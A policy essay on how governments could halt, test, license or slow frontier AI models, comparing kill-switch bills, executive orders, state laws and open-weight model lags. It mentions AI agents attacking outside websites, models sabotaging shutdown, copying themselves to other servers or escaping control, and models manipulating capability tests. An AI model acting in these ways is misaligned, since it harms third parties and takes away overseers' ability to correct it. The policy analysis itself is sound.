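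As with Fable 5, an order about one issue, here personal data, made the whole service unavailable. But the Garante had given its reasons at the start, and in April it published a list of changes OpenAI had to make. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to that use and added an age check, and the service returned on 28 April. The public list of conditions made the order much easier to end. The Garante's power would be less useful against a catastrophe, because a model can help someone build a weapon without breaking any rule about personal data.

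A country can also block access to a service. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, within about a day of each other because users had been getting it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia restored it conditionally about a week later, after promises of stronger safeguards. The European Commission instead opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms and left the service running.

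The two countries could act quickly because they already had the power to make internet providers block a site. Blocking Grok reduced casual abuse, but anyone with a VPN could get round the block, and Grok kept running elsewhere. A block would do very little against a determined attacker or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

### What the new proposals would allow

Lawmakers now want powers designed for AI. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published in November, recommends an emergency shutdown power. The developer would have to contain a problem first, and the state would step in if the developer couldn't or wouldn't, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The recommendation is a change of position for Governor Newsom, who vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024, as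 CalMatters notes.

Anthropic has written its own draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the text, which Politico obtained. In June the company had said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. Its draft would leave the decision to block a model to a judge.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
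|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model has sabotaged a shutdown, hidden its actions or slipped out of control, or its unintended conduct has caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading control |
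| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Measures | Any proportionate action, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Suspending the model or blocking its release |
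| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | For the legislature to set | None reported |
| Court review | Afterwards, in a federal appeals court; the company has 60 days to apply | Afterwards; the company can ask for a temporary block | Before any suspension |
| Expiry | No date | When the imminent danger has passed | None reported |

Other proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, which, as WLRN describes it, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other.

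The draft SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary powers to order a halt. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but a court would need a bill's exact wording to decide when the Secretary could use those powers. In California, a proposed ballot initiative would let a new commission with its own investigators issue emergency orders, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

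None of the three proposals in the table would clearly have allowed the Fable 5 order. The Kill Switch Act's triggers largely don't cover misuse, including through a jailbreak. Under the other two proposals, officials would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a few minor software flaws would not have been enough. If the government knew of a much more serious danger, it would have had to show a judge the evidence.

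The Kill Switch Act and California's power might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. The breach began in a test, which the Act excludes, and California's power is meant for companies that fail to act, whereas OpenAI acted once it knew. Until then, nobody knew which model to shut down, so a shutdown power would have been useless.

The largest disagreement is over who decides. A Homeland Security Secretary could sign an order at any hour after two phone calls. A judge could also act at night and is better protected from political pressure, but government lawyers would first have to assemble evidence and explain it to someone who may know nothing about AI. That might take a day, which is too long if somebody is copying the weights. Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own, so it would have made the order against Anthropic illegal.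 Senate negotiators have also discussed giving the courts a role, according to Reuters.

It would be better to let officials order a stop at once, but have the order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. The government could act as quickly as it needs to, and the company would not have to wait weeks for someone independent to look at the evidence.

The Kill Switch Act is stronger on checking that a company has obeyed. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this through audits, operating data or an on-site inspection. The U.S. House bill would also let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, which would help investigators after the shutdown.

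The bill's fine would be small for a large AI company. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so a $20 million fine would be less than a fifth of its daily revenue. The Secretary could impose the fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. If a company refused to stop a dangerous model, it would be faster for the Attorney General to ask a federal court to order the company to comply, which the bill also allows.

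### Objections to a shutdown power

Officials could shut down the wrong model, or the right one at a terrible moment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and that officials were more likely to use it in the wrong ways. He has a point about expertise, because a minister facing a sudden danger has to rely on testers who may never have seen the model before.

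The usual safeguard is to require a proportionate response. California would go further and require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, so officials would have to consider the alternatives. A weakness of the Kill Switch Act is that it tells the Secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but doesn't repeat this in the section on emergency orders. A short amendment could require officials to ask, before any shutdown, which hospitals and power companies use the model.

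The bill also offers no compensation for a mistaken order. If the government paid for clear mistakes, companies might cooperate more readily and officials would have a reason to be careful. But officials who feared a large payout might wait too long. Limiting payments to essential services, such as hospitals, would reduce this risk.

Political misuse is harder to prevent, because a government that wants to punish a company can nearly always find some fault in its models. An administration could threaten a shutdown to win a contract dispute, or to make a chatbot stop criticising the president. Thierer calls the power "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abuses it. His concern has some precedent in 2010, when Congress considered an emergency power over the internet and its supporters gave up partly because people feared for free speech.

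The best protection against this is to publish the reasons for an order and have it judged independently. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to report to Congress on what happened and what he ordered, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require him to publish any of the report. A better law would require a short public statement within a day or two. It would also require written advice from technical staff, such as those at CAISI, and the Secretary would have to explain why if he rejected it. California's plan for an investigation after every order would also help, although the Office of Emergency Services, which would investigate, helped develop the plan and might have to judge its own government's decision.

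An AI company could also challenge a stop order under the First Amendment, which protects speech, by arguing that its model's answers are speech or that its users have a right to receive them. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. They have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

The closest precedent also involves export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish encryption software, which US rules treated much like a weapon. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion and their decisions faced too little court review. The June letter had similar weaknesses. The court later withdrew the panel's ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government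 relaxed the rules before they decided it.

In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that Congress was trying to protect Americans' data from a foreign government and was not targeting particular opinions. An order to disable a model's help with pathogens would probably survive a court challenge for similar reasons. A complete shutdown is harder to defend because it also ends millions of harmless conversations, so officials would need to show why a filter or a block on some accounts wasn't enough.

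A last group of critics fears that the power would make people feel safer than they are. Thierer warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and do no more. He also notes that American law doesn't govern Chinese models. California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

These are good reasons not to rely on a shutdown power alone, but a power that works only in some cases is still worth having. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also expect it to help the industry. In a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust developers more if they can stop their own agents. This seems plausible for banks and hospitals, but he gives no evidence that it would speed up development.

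Regular testing is the best way to prevent false confidence in stop orders. California's plan would have companies prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would check those procedures periodically. The experts would also test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. If a company failed these checks, officials would know before an emergency that an order to that company might not work.

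### Reviewing an order and lifting it

An emergency order should be easy to issue and hard to prolong. The Kill Switch Act gets the first part right. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. He then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if he doesn't respond. The order stays in force throughout, so a company can wait a week for an answer.

The end of the process is worse, because the order has no expiry date and the bill contains no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift it once the danger has gone. If a company repairs its model on day 70, the 48 hours and the 60 days for going to the appeals court have both passed. The Secretary could still choose to lift the order, but the company would have to rely on his goodwill.

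American and European law already have better models. US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. They can extend it once for a similar period, or for longer if the other side agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that officials who block speech must go to court quickly and prove their case there. European data protection law lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own in some cross-border cases, for at most three months.

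A workable timetable for AI would be shorter at the start:

1. In the first hour, officials tell the company in writing which model and abilities the order covers, what harm they fear and who the company can call.
2. Within 24 hours, they give the company enough evidence to reproduce the problem, and publish a statement that leaves out anything an attacker could use.
3. Within 72 hours, they persuade a judge that the danger is credible and that a milder measure would not work. Otherwise the order ends.
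4. Within 14 days, testers from outside both the company and the deciding agency report on the danger and any repairs, and the government has to justify each extension afresh.

Some of the evidence will be secret. A judge can examine it in a closed hearing where a lawyer with security clearance represents the company. The lawyer may not be able to ask the company's engineers about the evidence, but a closed hearing is still far better than having nobody outside the government examine it.

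Under this timetable, the Fable 5 order would have reached a judge by the evening of Monday 15 June. The government would have had to explain why it was restricting people by nationality, and Anthropic could have proposed having its older model handle requests about software flaws. The testers' report would have been due on 26 June, the day the department actually began to ease the controls. If the danger was real, Anthropic might have lost its model for just as long, but the public would have known the reason.

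When officials issue an order, they should state the conditions for lifting it. "Improve security" is too vague. A usable condition for Fable 5 might have been that the reported method, and 50 variations on it, no longer produced help with serious software flaws beyond what other public models gave. Testers outside Anthropic would have had to confirm this. The company would then know what to fix, and officials would find it harder to add unrelated demands later.

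A condition like that also protects against restarting a model too early, as OpenAI did in August. A repaired model should return in stages, first to a few known users while testers watch its behavior, and then to everyone else. The order can stay partly in force during those weeks so officials can stop the model again without starting a new case.

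## Rules that can be made within months: agreements, executive orders and statutes

An emergency order stops one model, but the developer's next model may have the same weakness, and so may a competitor's. To prevent that, governments need rules that apply to every frontier developer before anything goes wrong. In 2026 the US government got companies to accept some safety commitments within weeks, but only by leaving them voluntary. Rules with penalties took about a year in California and more than four years in the European Union.

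### How long each instrument takes

The table shows the time from the first formal step, either a proposal or a signature, to the date the first duties applied or fell due.

| Instrument | Example | First step | First duties | Time | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 93 days | Bad publicity |
| Executive order | Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | 1 August 2026, for a voluntary framework | 60 days | No direct penalty |
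| Existing agency power | Fable 5 export order | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Hours | Criminal and civil penalties |
| State law | California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 359 days | Fines |
| Federal law | The law on TikTok's sale | 5 March 2024 | 19 January 2025 | 320 days | Fines for app stores and web hosts |
| EU law | AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | Over four years | Fines, since August 2026 |

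The export order was fast and forceful because it relied on a law Congress had passed in 2018. Whatever its faults, the order is a good argument for giving agencies suitable powers before they need them.

California moved faster than its 359 days suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener added transparency rules for frontier developers to an existing bill, SB 53, in July 2025. Governor Newsom signed it about twelve weeks later. Wiener could move quickly because Californians had been arguing about his previous bill, SB 1047, since February 2024, and because he left out one of its most disputed parts, which made developers liable for serious harm.

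Congress can also act quickly. It passed the TikTok law 50 days after members introduced it, but President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing it. Frontier AI bills have moved much more slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and split it into 11 bills, because up to eight committees would otherwise have had to consider it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate was still on its August recess in early September, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

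The November elections somewhat improved the prospects for a law. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him.

The EU took more than four years to apply its first duties to general-purpose models, but only eight months to postpone some of its other rules. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. They postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026* (2026) had reported these dates while negotiations continued.

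### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much a government can get companies to promise by asking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, for its xAI business, signed it in September. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed dates for some of its promises, which CNA (2026) lists, citing a White House statement.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should detect, among other things, a model getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

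No company faces a penalty for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission might take action against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, because it can police deceptive claims, but a company that openly broke its promise would risk only its reputation.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might be expected to check. If they helped write the standards, they would later be auditing their own work. CNA's account mentions no common test and no duty to publish what the auditors find, so six companies could all comply while doing very different things.

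The Accord is still useful as a stopgap. An auditor who starts work in January might find a badly isolated test environment months before any new federal law could require an audit. But a promise like this is weakest when a company most wants to break it, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its commitment to pause. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government instead of AI companies.

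### Executive Order 14409 and the informal approval of releases

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers, but it cannot create new crimes or fines for companies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes its main parts.

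Agencies had 30 or 60 days to strengthen their own cybersecurity. The Treasury was to create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Within 60 days, agencies had to establish a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. Under the framework, the government would get access to a model for 30 days before its wider release.

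An earlier version would have given the government 90 days. The White House pulled the order in May over worries that it would hold back American AI, and cut the period to meet the industry's concerns. Thirty days is enough for known tests, but probably too short for testers to develop and properly try out new ones. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until officials say so.

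The next president could cancel the order in a day. Trump cancelled President Biden's main order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how federal policy then turned towards winning a race with China.

The administration acted on two models before the voluntary framework was due. Ten days after signing the order, it restricted Fable 5, and later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Announcing the limited release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "Bad news" and said the company was working with the government to open it up quickly. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that this had formalised government approval of frontier releases.

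Calling the arrangement "formalised" is too strong, because nothing was written down. A developer has no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials' answers and nowhere to appeal. Its one large advantage is that officials can use it within days for a danger nobody has legislated for.

It's also unclear who decides whether to restrict a model. According to Slaughter and May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly the contact for Amazon's warning about Anthropic, although he does not oversee AI testing. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration which laws it would rely on to restrict models and which officials would decide. A government that wants to keep the informal system could fix much of this in a week by publishing the answers and a time limit for each review.

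### Testing before release

The obvious replacement for informal approval is a law requiring developers to let others test a model before release. The developer gives testers a nearly finished version, the testers look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, and the developer fixes the problems they find. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the United States already vets cars and medicines and should do the same for its most powerful models.

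Such a system can fail if the testers are overworked. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each model, even if it did nothing else. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have raised the budget to $100 million a year, or $5 million a model, and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

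Legislators also have to decide what happens if the tests aren't finished in time. If the developer may then release its model, it has a reason to submit the model late and answer questions slowly. If it must wait, delays by the testers, such as those caused by staff illness at CAISI, could hold up a useful model. A fair compromise would give testers a short deadline and allow one extension for a stated reason.

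Testing before public release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the public could use the model involved. The draft SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before internal deployment as well. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would place government evaluators inside the companies to run these tests.

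### Independent verifiers

Other bills would give much of this work to private organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, an auditor would check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, and a licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether the plan, if followed, is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports separating these jobs, which makes sense because a company with a useless plan could pass an audit by following it.

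All developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish reports on their new models. Only the largest developers would need a verifier, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are about five. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that ignored one duty for 100 days could therefore owe $100 million, while the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

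Illinois has already made outside audits compulsory for large frontier developers. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls it the first law to require such audits. But the annual audits start only in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and they check whether companies follow their own policies. The law doesn't add a verifier to judge whether those policies are adequate.

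Supporters of private verifiers say the government can't simply run the tests itself because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this case for FRONTIER. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of assessors. The institute is probably right about rules needed within a year, because CAISI already has testers and can hire outside specialists, whereas a licensing office would have to write its rules and then find verifiers to license.

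The greatest weakness of private verifiers is that the company they check usually chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. An AI verifier with only five possible customers would have even more reason to keep each one happy.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to private auditing of AI. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This would have rewarded companies for getting certified, but also for finding the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A stronger arrangement would have companies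 pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the certifier.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until someone approves it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create such a system for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as putting the administration's current practice into law.

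A licensing requirement gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, because it cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. It would also replace secret understandings with a decision that a court can review. But the same power lets a slow regulator hold up harmless models, and a president could misuse a refusal just as he could misuse a shutdown order.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies instead of individual models, somewhat as governments charter banks. Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, with renewal every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). High-risk systems would separately need federal approval. The plan would also restructure boards and break up companies, but it doesn't yet define an "AI company", and nobody could put it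 into effect within months.

The main federal bills now stand as follows.

| | FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is revising it | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Original bill in a House committee | Just introduced | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
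| Who does the checking | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main condition for release | Publish a report on the model | Get approval | Meet government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

On paper, SAFE is the strongest of the three. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim its costs. But most of its measures would begin 18 months after it passed, which is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in 131 days, less than a quarter of that time.

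Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to recruit evaluators and write standards, but not every duty needs to wait 18 months. Companies could give CAISI's existing testers access from the first month, and the duties that depend on new standards could start later.

### Limits on the pace of development

Testing models one at a time may not be enough if each new model helps build the next. SAFE is the first bill to address this directly. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

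A rule that limits the speed of AI development has to be based on something measurable. Computing power is the easiest to measure, because cloud providers keep billing records and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same machines. If a rule let a company double the computing power in its training runs each year, and better methods made each unit three times as productive over the same year, the effective computing power would still rise sixfold.

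Measures of capability track the danger more closely, but they depend on tests that a company or its model might manipulate. A test also cannot show that a new model is stronger than one that already got a perfect score, as Astra did on ExploitBench.

Human oversight is even harder to define. A company could have a researcher approve every experiment its AI agents propose, but if they proposed 500 a day, the researcher would have less than a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. Inspectors would have to check how often people rejected or changed proposals, and whether they had time to understand them.

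Dario Amodei's suggestion of a possible 60- to 90-day wait is much easier to check. A company couldn't use a powerful new model to develop its successor until the wait was over. A company that builds each generation in 90 days, with the previous one's help, would produce about four generations a year. A 60-day wait before each new cycle would cut this to 2.4, and a 90-day wait would cut it to two. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would leave it at 3.5. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

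Somebody inside the company would have to check the logs. SAFE would use government evaluators. Amodei wants independent ones with "employee-like access", and Schiff also argued for compulsory independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The evaluators would need to see records from every data centre the company used, because a forbidden experiment could run on a cloud account missing from any official list.

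The sides disagree about how far to go. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think his proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied that AI "too powerful for humans to control" must be illegal. The ban also has a measurement problem, because inspectors would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it.

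A waiting period is the most practical of these rules for the coming year. It uses dates that companies can record now, and legislators can lengthen it if it proves too short. Binding limits on capability growth need better tests than exist now, and a badly chosen limit on computing power could mostly benefit companies that found ways to avoid it.

### Federal law and stronger state laws

Federal pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can make its rules a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may build on.

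Technology companies have long wanted a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of rules for the five or so largest frontier developers.

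An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the White House can pressure legislators. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leadership that a Republican's AI transparency bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Companies reasonably object to conflicting rules. If three states each required a different audit of the same model, engineers would spend time on paperwork that added no safety. In practice, the states with frontier laws have mostly copied each other. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that New York's governor proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's wording. Illinois also started from SB 53 and added audits.

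A ceiling could also remove working rules years before their replacements begin. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its pre-emption would make it harmful on balance. Anthropic's draft bill has the same weakness. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the country would give up important state laws in exchange for more transparency and little enforcement.

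Federal proposals have since moved towards setting a minimum standard that states can exceed. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred new state duties on developers in three areas, including audits, but Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

A federal floor leaves open the difficult question of who decides whether a state law is stronger. If a state requires more frequent audits than Congress does but exempts more companies, a court might have to compare the two laws as a whole, which could take years. Congress could avoid most of this by letting a company subject to both laws follow the stricter rule on each point.

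### The costs of haste and of delay

In 2024, Colorado enacted a broad law on discrimination by AI systems about five weeks after the bill was introduced. It then postponed the law and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. This is the best recent example for people who think haste makes bad AI law, but the replacement may reflect pressure as much as poor drafting. The state was facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

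Laws written quickly in a crisis can create vague powers that last a long time. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later used one of its sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised this.

SB 53 shows that legislating quickly need not be reckless. Its main provisions took about twelve weeks, but the experts and companies concerned had already spent more than a year arguing over similar ideas. Legislators can prepare in the same way by drafting bills, holding hearings and settling definitions before a crisis. The sponsors of SAFE published an outline for criticism on 19 November and a full draft 13 days later, so Congress would at least have a text that people had read if a disaster happened in January.

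*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would push a weak bill through between the November election and January, when the new Congress meets. Rushing can therefore favour the side already in power, as well as produce mistakes.

Delay benefits the largest developers because, while rules stay voluntary, they can shape the standards that later become law. Slaughter and May advises companies that engaging early may let them do this. The six signatories of the Accord have a head start because they are already writing their own minimum standards.

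But delay does not always help the opponents of regulation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that each failure in Washington gave states time to pass something stronger, so any later federal deal would require larger concessions. Not all of the largest companies want delay either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Rules can even protect them from smaller competitors, because a $10 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion but 10% from one that earns $100 million. This is a good reason to keep the heaviest duties for the largest developers, as most of these bills do.

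A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, is a common remedy for hasty drafting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have ended its audit duties and its freeze on state laws after three years. Sunsets don't reliably end temporary measures. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that had expiry dates. A deadlocked Congress could also let useful audits lapse while the danger was growing. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency powers and freezes on state law. For safety duties, it is better to require a review and keep the duty in force until legislators vote to change it.

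The other common remedy is to write the goal into the statute and let an agency set the technical standards, which it can update as models change. This only works if the agency exists and does the job. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill creates the responsible office in a single line, then requires it to write the rules for safety plans, for licensing verifiers, and for deciding when a modified model needs a new report. Until the office finished those rules, much of the law would have no practical content.

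In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules for burying hazardous waste, and provided that burial would be banned automatically if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency largely met them. An AI law could likewise set a simple default, such as 30 days of CAISI testing before any new frontier model goes into internal or public use. The default would apply from a fixed date and end only when the responsible agency had better rules ready.

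## Protecting society when a model cannot be stopped

Laws and shutdown orders do little about an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Restricting one company's model also doesn't stop another company from publishing an equally capable one a few months later. In these cases a restriction only delays the danger, and its value depends on how people use the delay.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, urge governments to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability after it has spread. They compare it to climate policy, where countries prepare for a warmer world as well as cutting emissions. Adaptation includes avoidance, which makes an attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping materials from the attacker; defence, which makes the attempt more likely to fail; and remedies, such as a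 hospital's backup generator, which limit the damage if it succeeds. The paper doesn't assess how well particular measures work.

### How long a restriction lasts

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which UK AISI published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as a closed model from the previous November. UK AISI trusts this second result less because it has few such simulations, and they contain no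 active defenders.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more estimates of the lag. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its index of cyber ability. In May, it had estimated that open models were four months behind on general ability, or 8 points on its main index. Epoch compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the lag is growing.

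Even a short lag behind closed models can mean a large difference in ability when those models are improving fast. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed GLM-5.2, was also far behind the leading models.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, an equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November, but UK AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict when open models would match such a large jump. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

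At least one dangerous ability spread sooner. On 8 June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos could quickly turn published security fixes into working attacks. By 29 October, less than five months later, Epoch AI had shown that an open-weight model could do this before some users received the fixes.

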